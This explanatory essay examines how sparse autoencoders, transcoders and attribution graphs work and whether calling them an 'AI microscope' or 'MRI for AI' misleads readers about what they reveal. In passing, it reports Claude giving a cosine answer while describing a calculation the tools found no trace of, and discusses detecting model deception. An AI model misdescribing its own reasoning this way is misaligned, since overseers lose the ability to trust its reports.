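# "AI microscope" and "MRI for AI": what the comparisons imply about sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

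## The two phrases and the tools they describe

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers feed enormous amounts of text to a network of simple arithmetic units, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until it predicts the next piece of text well. The developers do not write the steps the network uses to make its predictions, and reading the numbers one by one does not reveal them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to reconstruct those steps and explain them in terms a person can follow.

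In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that it was trying to build "a kind of AI microscope". The phrase appears in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to two technical papers, and refers to the tools in those papers. The tools were unfinished, but the researchers had already applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model. A month later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used "MRI for AI" to describe something that did not exist yet, a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models. He bet that interpretability would get there within five to ten years. Google DeepMind also uses the microscope comparison in *Gemma Scope*, the web page for a set of free tools, where it writes that sparse autoencoders "act as microscopes" for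 single layers of a model.

The tools are sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs. All three can be explained with the introductory example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), one of Anthropic's two papers. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model might do the same, or it might have memorized the ending of a similar sentence in its training data. We can't tell which from the answer alone.

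### Tokens, layers and activations

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little. The list it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Attention and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) change the activations. Attention moves information between tokens, which is how anything computed at "Dallas" can reach the last word, "is", where the model has to produce the answer. The MLP works on each token separately. It passes the token's activation through a large set of neurons, each of which adds up its inputs using learned weights and outputs a single number. Both components add their results to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts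 the total at "is" into a score for every token it could produce next, and "Austin" scores highest.

The obvious way to look inside a model is to find out what each neuron responds to. This worked fairly well for image models. Amodei recalls a neuron that detected cars based partly on whether neurons for wheels were active lower in the picture. When Anthropic's researchers tried the same with language models in 2021, they found some neurons with a clear function, but most were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". Such neurons are called polysemantic.

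The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) sets out the standard account. Each concept has a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the list of numbers, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength. A list of *n* numbers allows only *n* directions at right angles to each other. If the model needs more, some must overlap, and reading off one concept then also picks up traces of the concepts whose directions overlap with it.

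Concepts can share units as long as few of them are present at once. In the smallest case, two concepts share a single number, and the network stores one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. If the two almost never occur together, keeping only the positive part of the number recovers the first concept, and keeping only the negative part recovers the second. Shi and colleagues note that the error of this method approaches zero as the concepts become rarer, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each concept unexplained. The drawback is that a single unit now responds to two unrelated concepts.

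Superposition may not be the only reason neurons are polysemantic. The same survey points out that they can be polysemantic even when no directions overlap, because the directions do not line up with the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, and traced computations on the neurons themselves. That weakens the case for giving up on neurons, but it came after most of the tools below, whose builders took superposition as their starting point.

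### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is the sum of a few directions out of a very long list, it should be possible to recover the list. A list of this kind is a sparse dictionary, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns one by rebuilding a model's activations. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation *x* of *n* numbers and computes *M* numbers from it, where *M* is much larger than *n*, and sets nearly all of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each number that is left by its own direction and adds everything up. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*:

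f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f holds the *M* numbers, x̂ is the rebuilt activation, the columns of W_dec are the directions, and W_enc, b_enc and b_dec are further numbers that the SAE learns. The function σ does the zeroing. In Google DeepMind's version it leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, learned separately for each unit, and replaces it with zero otherwise. Each of the *M* units is a feature, and a feature is active when its number is not zero. (McDougall and colleagues say "latent" instead, and keep "feature" for the concepts that the model itself supposedly uses. Much of the literature does not separate the two.)

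Training adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features and λ sets how much each one adds to the total. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy the activation almost perfectly by switching on thousands of features, but a researcher would learn nothing from the result. If the penalty were very high, the SAE would switch on hardly any features and rebuild little of the activation. Researchers choose the balance between accuracy and sparsity, as well as the size of the dictionary. The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues trained range from about 16,000 features to about a million, with targets of between 10 and 150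 active features at a time.

People assign meanings to features after training, because nothing in the loss refers to meaning. They collect passages on which a feature is active and look for what the passages have in common. They often find something. Amodei mentions a feature for literal or figurative hedging or hesitating, and one for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down while the model runs. Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

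### Transcoders

An SAE breaks down an activation at one point in the model. For the Dallas prompt, SAEs could show that a feature for Dallas is active at one layer and a feature for Texas at a later one. They could not show how the model got from Dallas to Texas, because the MLP layers in between compute with polysemantic neurons.

A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it reads an MLP layer's input and predicts that layer's output. Its reconstruction error is ‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the MLP's actual output and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction. A transcoder feature therefore represents a step in the computation. It could, for instance, detect the pattern for "Dallas" in the input and write the pattern for "Texas" to the output. Transcoders also simplify the mathematics. Once researchers hold attention fixed, one feature's direct influence on the input of a later one is linear, so doubling the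 first feature's activity doubles its contribution. McDougall and colleagues use a variant, the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map alongside the features. The map handles whatever the MLP merely passes along, leaving the features to account for the rest.

Anthropic's second paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, goes further with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A per-layer transcoder (PLT) serves a single MLP layer. But a model may build up one concept over several layers, and a set of PLTs will then spread it over several features. A CLT feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so that one feature can do the work of many. The predicted output of layer ℓ is the sum of what the features at every layer up to ℓ write to it:

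ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for k = 1, …, ℓ

where a(k) holds the activities of the features that read at layer k. Training covers all layers at once and adds up their reconstruction errors. The penalty differs a little from the simple count above: it grows with a feature's contribution but levels off, so that a feature that is already strongly active costs little more if it becomes stronger.

This simplifies the diagrams but makes the CLT much larger. Each layer needs its own set of weights for every later layer, so the CLT's size grows with the square of the number of layers. Lindsey and colleagues used a CLT with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues say that the steps that follow would also work with PLTs, or even plain neurons, and still give useful insights.

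### From a replacement model to a graph

With a trained CLT, researchers can build a replacement model, which is a copy of the original with transcoders in place of the MLP layers and the attention layers unchanged. The copy's errors accumulate from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but without high confidence. The best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time.

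For a single prompt, researchers can build a more accurate replacement for the original model, called the local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each of the others) and freeze them, along with some scaling factors. Then, at every layer and token, they add back the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoders' prediction. These steps make the local replacement model's output match the original's exactly on that prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the match does not guarantee that the two models work in the same way.

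The attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on the prompt. Its nodes represent the prompt's tokens, the features active at each token, the candidate outputs, and the reconstruction error at each layer and token. The error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, and they have no known meaning.

The edges show how much one node contributes directly to another:

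contribution of s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight sums all the linear routes from the output of *s* to the input of *t*, including routes through the frozen attention. In an invented example, if the "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and its weight to the "Texas" feature is 0.5, the edge is worth 2. If a feature for "state" adds 1 and an error node subtracts 0.5, the "Texas" feature receives 2.5 in all, and it becomes active if 2.5 is above its threshold. Because the contributions add up, the graph accounts for the whole input of every feature in it.

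Because the method freezes attention, a graph can show that information about Texas arrived at the word "is", but not why attention moved it there. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their small model completes with "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. They suspect it matters mainly by steering attention, which the method leaves out. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain attention patterns through features and include the results in the graph.

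### Pruning and grouping

A full graph is too big to inspect. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. So a pruning algorithm estimates how much each node and edge influences the output, directly or through other nodes, and discards the weak ones. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, this removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behavior the graph explains by about 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges usually remain.

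The rest of the work is manual. Researchers label the features that matter and group those with similar roles into supernodes, the boxes in the published diagrams. In the acronym example, three separate features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, so the three go into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. Some supernodes contain features that fit poorly. In another of their examples, the supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player.

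Anthropic estimated that this takes a few hours of effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. It also takes judgment, and Lindsey and colleagues call their finished diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

### What the Dallas graph shows

In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" supernode promotes a "Texas" supernode. In parallel, the features for the word "capital" promote a group labeled "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin", and the model outputs "Austin". These are the two steps a person would take. But the graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that real two-step reasoning and shortcut reasoning coexist in the model.

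The graph describes the replacement model, so its account of the original model is a hypothesis. To test it, the researchers changed groups of features inside the original model and observed what happened. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

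In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if the state played no part in its answer. However, the intervention was strong. The researchers suppressed each feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value, and features never go below zero on their own. The swap therefore shows that the route through the state can determine the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much that route contributes when nobody intervenes.

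The versions for a general audience omit the shortcut. In its post, Anthropic wrote that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". In his essay, Amodei describes only the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

### The tools in late 2026

Anyone can now try this on a small model. In May 2025, Anthropic released a free library for making attribution graphs, along with an interface on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The first demonstrations used two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced that the library also supports PLTs trained by researchers at Meta. They also presented work by a group called OpenMOSS, which has built "complete replacement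 models" with sparse units for attention as well as for the MLPs. These run on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and the example shown is again Dallas and Austin.

Google DeepMind's current set, Gemma Scope 2, has SAEs and skip transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. These models come in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (a model's adjustable internal numbers), and only the two smallest have CLTs. The team released the set even though it had "deprioritized" fundamental research on tools like SAEs, as it said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Others continue to train SAEs. Neuronpedia now lists SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, along with Alibaba's Qwen Scope set.

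Anthropic's emphasis has moved to natural language autoencoders. In February 2026, in the system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still named attribution graphs and SAE features among its practical tools for investigating the model's behavior. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 used natural language autoencoders to analyze the models' internals. Such a tool has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into ordinary text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) criticizes the company's older tools for producing "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret". The new texts are easier to read, but some are false. One quoted a phrase about a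 white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation.

Anthropic is still developing SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, includes a new kind that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

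## What "microscope" and "MRI" lead a reader to expect

People who look at a picture from a microscope or a scanner usually assume that the structure in the picture is really in the object (neutrality) and that the picture leaves out nothing important (coverage).

An instrument is neutral if the structure it shows is there whichever instrument people use. A second accurate instrument, built on other principles, would then divide the object into the same parts. An instrument has coverage if it shows all or nearly all of what people point it at. Coverage comes in degrees, but a figure such as 60 percent makes sense only if someone has first said what the object is and how to count its parts.

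An instrument can be neutral or complete without being both. A sailor's chart is neutral, because any competent surveyor would draw the same coastline, but it leaves the land behind the coast empty. A map of postal districts is complete, because every address in the country belongs to a district, but the postal service drew the boundaries to suit its delivery rounds and could have drawn them elsewhere.

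A sparse dictionary could fall short on coverage or on neutrality. Suppose a model computes with a million concepts and a dictionary recovers half a million of them, each exactly as the model uses it. That dictionary is neutral, but its coverage is only 50 percent. Now suppose a second dictionary rebuilds every activation without error, but a third, trained with slightly different settings, does so equally well with different features. Coverage is complete, but the features depend partly on the training settings and not only on the model.

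Developers have always had complete coverage of a model in the sense that they can read every parameter and record every activation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, but adds that the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". *On optimism for interpretability*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful, describing whatever happens in a model as "fully observable if we just knew how to look". Since developers don't need a microscope to get the numbers, the coverage that matters here is how much of the computation the features and the connections between them explain.

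### When a blank area means that nothing is there

Neutrality and coverage together support a third expectation, that a blank area in the picture has nothing in it. Neither is enough alone. The interior of the sailor's chart is blank because nobody surveyed it, so it may contain a mountain range. The postal map has no blank areas, but its index doesn't list the mountains because they lie across eleven districts, none of which is named after them.

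If a researcher finds no feature for deception in a model, the dictionary may have missed the concept or divided it among features with other labels. The researcher has to rule out both possibilities before concluding that the model does not represent deception.

Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku is careful about interpreting missing features in its study of poems. When the model writes a rhyming couplet, it often activates features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" to go with "grab it", before it begins the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they investigated. They leave two explanations open for the rest: the cross-layer transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or the model may not always plan. We can't tell which is right from the count alone, because the researchers would have seen the same result if the model planned every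 poem and the transcoder had features for half of the planned words.

The bolder reading appears in Anthropic's post for a general audience. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it cannot easily work out, Claude sometimes gives an answer and describes a calculation. Anthropic wrote that its techniques "reveal no evidence at all of that calculation having occurred", and presented the answer as made up. This null result is stronger evidence than the one from the poems because the researchers had a comparison. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the tools detected the intermediate step, the square root of 64, so they can detect at least one calculation of roughly this kind. That makes Anthropic's conclusion plausible, but a cosine may well involve features that a square root does not, and the post does not address the possibility that the dictionary lacks them.

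### Exploring and diagnosing

The microscope comparison doesn't depend on this third expectation. Biologists use microscopes to explore, and a biologist who sees a new kind of cell has learned something even if most of the tissue is out of view. Lindsey and colleagues claim this kind of success. They call their examples "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a particular mechanism operates in certain contexts, and they judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible. Discoveries made with poor coverage can still be sound, but poor neutrality puts them in doubt because they may be partly products of the instrument.

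"MRI" implies more complete coverage than "microscope" does. Doctors order scans to find out what is wrong, and the most valuable result is often that nothing is. A scanner that images only a third of the brain cannot give that result, however sharp its pictures are. Amodei has this diagnostic use in mind when he hopes for a "brain scan" of a model that would probably catch a wide range of problems.

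Lindsey and colleagues make the important claim about the microscope near the end of their paper, where they write that they want to look at the system "with as few assumptions as possible", so that the results can surprise them. Some results did, including one in the poetry study. They had expected the model to improvise, choosing its rhyme only at the end of the line, but found that it planned instead. Because this finding contradicted their guess, it can't simply have been a product of that guess.

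An unexpected finding could still be an artifact of the tool, because a sparse dictionary has built-in assumptions, above all that an activation is a sum of a few features. The researchers claim to start without ready-made hypotheses about how the model works, which is a real advantage but doesn't make the method neutral.

### The argument that the words mislead

A critic could object to the two comparisons like this:

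1. "Microscope" and "MRI" lead readers to expect neutrality and coverage.
2. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs have neither.
3. So the words mislead readers about these tools.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because readers might begin with the wrong expectation and lose it two paragraphs later, when the author lists the tool's limits. The critic's argument works only if the expectation survives those caveats. It also applies only to tools that exist, and "MRI for AI" is mostly Amodei's name for a goal. Used that way, the phrase doesn't misdescribe today's tools, although it can give people a wrong idea of what those tools might become.

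We can measure whether the tools have neutrality and coverage, but what the words suggest is partly a matter of interpretation. The critic's strongest support on that question comes from Amodei's essay, which says that Anthropic and the wider field have been trying to create the equivalent of an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". "Fully" is a claim of coverage, and "reveal" suggests neutrality because one can only reveal what is already there.

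Amodei acknowledges that this is still far off. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the company had found about 3 percent at best. But that percentage makes sense only if the billion concepts are already in the model, separate from each other and countable. Amodei therefore assumes that the method is neutral in the same sentence in which he concedes that its coverage is poor.

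He also uses the phrase for existing methods, crediting "the MRI of interpretability" when he describes how researchers can already turn features up and down.

To some readers, "MRI" suggests limitations and false findings. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary against the whole approach, says that real MRI scans can show which areas of the brain go with certain tasks but "cannot trace a person's thoughts, neuron by neuron". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI machine and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Some brain regions seemed to respond, because the standard statistics of the time allowed such false positives. The paper argues that interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can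 likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A neuroscientist may well think of the salmon first, but most other people know MRI from hospitals. Amodei sets his own comparison there, with a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again.

Anthropic's microscope post is harder to fault. Its line "So we look inside" suggests a direct view, although the researchers mostly look at a replacement model. But before the case studies begin, Anthropic warns readers about both coverage and neutrality. It says that even on short, simple prompts the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation", and that the mechanisms it finds "may have some artifacts based on our tools" that do not reflect the underlying model.

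The rest of the post reads as if that paragraph were not there. Anthropic writes without qualification that "Claude plans ahead", and near the end of its example about faked calculations it mentions "the ability to trace Claude's actual internal reasoning". A reader who skipped that paragraph would have little reason to suspect that some of this reasoning might be an artifact of the tool.

The critic's first premise is half wrong about the technical paper. Lindsey and colleagues use "microscope" to mean a partial view: "Like any microscope, our tools are limited in what they can see". They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their published cases as "undoubtedly a biased sample". In a note to a passage that compares features with cells, they also concede that cells are well-defined whereas their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". This weakens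 the suggestion of neutrality, because it is hard to maintain that a feature is there whatever the instrument if one cannot yet say exactly what a feature is. But the concession is in a side note in a very long paper, and few of the people who have heard of the "AI microscope" will have read it.

### What the press passed on

Most readers met these tools in news stories. Kahn (2025) reported the research for Fortune on the day Anthropic published it, in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*. He compared the tool to fMRI, a brain scan that tracks activity through changes in the blood's oxygen, and did not mention a microscope. The scanner comparison was therefore already being applied to existing tools a month before Amodei's essay.

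Kahn doesn't discuss the method's limits until the last paragraphs of his story, but he is more specific than Anthropic's own post about what it misses. He writes that the method is only an approximation, that neurons outside the circuits it identifies may play a critical role, and that it does not capture changes in attention. He omits the warning about artifacts, so readers learn that the method's results may be incomplete but not that they may also be wrong.

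He comes closest to addressing neutrality when he quotes Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, who said that the method yields "pieces that are new, that aren't like the original neurons". The quotation could prompt a reader to ask whether the pieces are part of the model or a product of the method, but in the article it comes across as a selling point.

Kahn's story also contains the line about "no evidence at all" of a calculation, but applies it to an "easier question" that the model can answer almost instantly. In Anthropic's post, the line is about the harder question, the cosine. Finding no calculation is evidence that the model made its answer up only if the question requires one, and an easy question may not.

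Waters (2025) says less about the methods' limits in *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought*, an article for Campus Technology. The article reduces the coverage warning to part of one sentence near the end, which calls the methods "still limited, capturing only fractions of a model's internal activity", and it doesn't mention artifacts. Waters also quotes Anthropic's blog post as saying that the company is "dissecting artificial neurons". The current post has no such sentence, and the phrase suggests a more direct view than the method provides.

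Other outlets used the language of brain scans. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes circuits that "light up" when Claude responds to a prompt. ZME Science's *We don't know how AI works* uses the MRI comparison more carefully, presenting Amodei's instrument as a future "moonshot goal."

These few articles are not a representative sample of the coverage, so they cannot show how often caveats get lost. Both reporters passed on the warning that the tool shows only part of the model, which is easy to understand, but left out the warning that it may show things that are not there. That warning is harder to fit into a news story because the reporter would have to explain how a tool that learns its own units can add structure that is not in the model.

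The press has treated later tools similarly. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts* described a new Anthropic method as "something close to a mind-reading tool". Developers can drop the caveats too. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, complains that Anthropic's announcement of natural language autoencoders skipped three structural problems that the company's own paper acknowledges.

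### Whether pictures of the inside persuade people

An article without caveats misleads readers only if they believe more than they should. Psychologists have tested whether pictures of brain scans, the closest precedent, lead readers to do so.

McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 students three short, badly reasoned news articles about invented brain studies. One article concluded that watching television improves math skills because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, and rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. The pictures added no information, but the articles with brain images got the highest ratings.

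In a second experiment, with 128 students, brain images also did better than colorful maps of brain activity that looked less like a brain. This result is less certain because the reported statistic (t = 1.85) reaches the usual threshold for significance only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies, and those who saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion. The effect sizes were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40, which count as small to medium.

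The finding became famous, but it replicated poorly. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with 1,971 people in all. When they pooled their results with the original data, the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment. They concluded that the picture had little to no influence. They also noted that McCabe and Castel had not overstated their findings, but many scholars who cited them had.

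Neuroscience language had more effect than pictures. Michael and colleagues also ran five replications of a different study, in which irrelevant neuroscience language made bad explanations seem more satisfying. The replications found the same effect, at 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. One explanation they offer for the difference is that the article about lie detection was already full of neuroscience, so the picture had little to add.

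The effect of wording varies. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, tested 430 people online and found that superfluous neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. In their classroom exercise with 887 biology and biochemistry students, it seemed to have the opposite effect. Good explanations averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to 2.

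If these results carry over to AI, the critic should worry more about the word "microscope" than about the diagrams, and more about general readers than about specialists. It is far from certain that they do, because the experiments added irrelevant facts about the brain to an explanation rather than comparing a tool to a familiar instrument. *From tools to thieves* (2025) cites decades of separate research on metaphors, which shows that the metaphors people use for subjects like crime and illness can change their behavior without their noticing. But that study is about the public's metaphors for AI itself, not for the tools used to look inside it.

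The nearest test with an AI model is *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), in which 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot. About half then saw a circular diagram of the chatbot's predicted personality, with traits such as empathy and sycophancy. The researchers had computed these predictions from the activations of a small Llama model. After ten minutes of chatting, the people who had seen the diagram trusted their chatbot more than the others did (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, p = 0.042), but they were no more confident that they could predict its unintended behavior.

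These results are weak evidence for a critic's fear that a persuasive picture will increase people's trust without making them more confident in their predictions. The difference in trust was the only significant result among ten comparisons of the two groups' answers, and could easily be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly in how much each person's trust had changed since the start. The diagram also did not show sparse autoencoder features or an attribution graph, and the researchers measured trust in a chatbot rather than belief in a claim about how a model works.

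A newer study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), also suggests that words affect how people respond to an explanation. People saw visual explanations of AI decisions, either alone or with text written by a language model. The text raised their trust (effect size 0.39) and their sense of understanding (0.47). The understanding scores are people's own ratings, so they don't show whether the text helped people understand the system or only made them feel that they did.

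Nobody appears to have directly tested how these comparisons affect what readers expect of sparse autoencoders or attribution graphs. Researchers could do so without much difficulty by giving people the same article about a language model, calling the tool a "microscope" in one version and an "approximate copy of the model" in another, with and without the graph, and with and without the two caveats. The most useful question to ask afterwards would be how sure readers are that there is no deception if the tool finds no sign of it.

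## Reconstruction error: what a sparse dictionary leaves out

Every sparse dictionary fails to reconstruct part of the activations, and researchers usually publish how much, so reconstruction error is the easiest measure of coverage to find. But it measures coverage of the activations, and a dictionary can have a low error while missing most of a model's concepts or much of what drives its behavior.

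### Error and sparsity

A raw squared distance means little on its own, because some models have much longer activations than others. Researchers therefore compare it with the error they would make by guessing the average activation every time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) do this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI's paper on dictionaries for GPT-4:

normalized error = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

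Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always returns the average scores 1, or 100 percent. Many papers report variance explained instead, so a normalized error of 20 percent becomes 80 percent variance explained.

Reconstruction error has to be reported with L0, the average number of features active per token. Lowering one tends to raise the other, because a decoder with fewer directions to add together can't get as close to the activation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, using SAEs with 8,192 features. The residual was 0.280 with 32 active features, 0.242 with 64 and 0.215 with 128, so using four times as many active features reduced it by less than a quarter.

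A dictionary can have both low error and low L0 and still not be useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature, by storing a separate direction for each activation.

Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials suggested that this gave interpretable graphs. They could have reduced the reconstruction error by allowing more active features.

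### What Anthropic's dictionaries leave out

The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalized error of about 11.5 percent. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, and an error of 21.7 percent. The error was almost twice as high for Haiku even though its transcoder had more features and more of them were active. The training data and sparsity settings also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison. But Gao and colleagues found the same tendency in a series of models built like GPT-4, where larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active features.

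The percentages make the errors look smaller than they are. Ameisen and colleagues train on squared error, and the usual normalized measure is squared too. If theirs is, the error's relative length is the square root of the reported fraction, which for Claude 3.5 Haiku is √0.217, or about 0.47. If the real output of an MLP layer lies 10 units from the average output, the error is then 4.7 units long, compared with 3.4 units for the 18-layer model. If no rescaling would improve the fit, the error is at right angles to the rebuilt output, which then points about 28 degrees away from the real one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

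Anthropic's earlier SAEs left out more. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each explained at least 65 percent of the variance with fewer than 300 features active per token. Up to 35 percent of the variance could therefore be missing, which corresponds to an error vector up to 59 percent as long as the activation.

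About 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they were not active once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Only about 12 million were left. This lowers the 3 percent coverage that Amodei's figures imply, because his count of features seems to include the dead ones. Without them, it would be about 1 percent. (Some of the dead features may represent concepts too rare to turn up in the sample.)

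The same SAE therefore explains at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations but represents perhaps 1 percent of the model's concepts. Common concepts account for most of the variance, and SAEs tend to learn them first, so a dictionary can miss nearly all the rare concepts and still have a reasonably low reconstruction error.

### From activations to behavior

To find out what the missing part does, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. Gao and colleagues did this at one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model, using an SAE with 16 million features. The SAE scored 98.2 percent on a common scale where replacing the activations with zeros counts as 0 percent and the intact model counts as 100 percent.

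Gao and colleagues don't trust this measure, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They instead compared GPT-4 with the SAE in place to language models trained with less computing power. It predicted text as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. This figure may overstate the damage, since prediction improves so slowly with computing power that a small loss in prediction corresponds to a large drop in computing power. Still, the damage came from replacing the activations at only one layer.

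Errors compound in a replacement model because earlier errors change the input to each later transcoder, which was not trained on such altered inputs. This helps explain why the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the 18-layer model on only 50 percent of the test prompts.

The choice of prompts affects how that number should be interpreted. Ameisen and colleagues drew short passages at random from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. To remove "boring" tokens, they kept only cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. In one remaining prompt, the model has to complete a character's farewell with "luck", and in another, from a patent, it has to describe an optical fiber as optically "coupled".

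On half of these prompts, a graph of the uncorrected replacement would explain an answer that the original did not give, which is a good reason to add the errors back, as the local replacement model does. But the 50 percent figure doesn't mean that the replacement has lost half of the original's ability. The filter lowered the score by removing easy tokens, and the two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text. It also kept only prompts that the original gets right, so every mismatch is a mistake by the replacement. A separately trained model of equal ability would make some mistakes on these prompts too, because it would be unsure about different words. The figure applies only to the 18-layer model, whose reconstruction error was about half that of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

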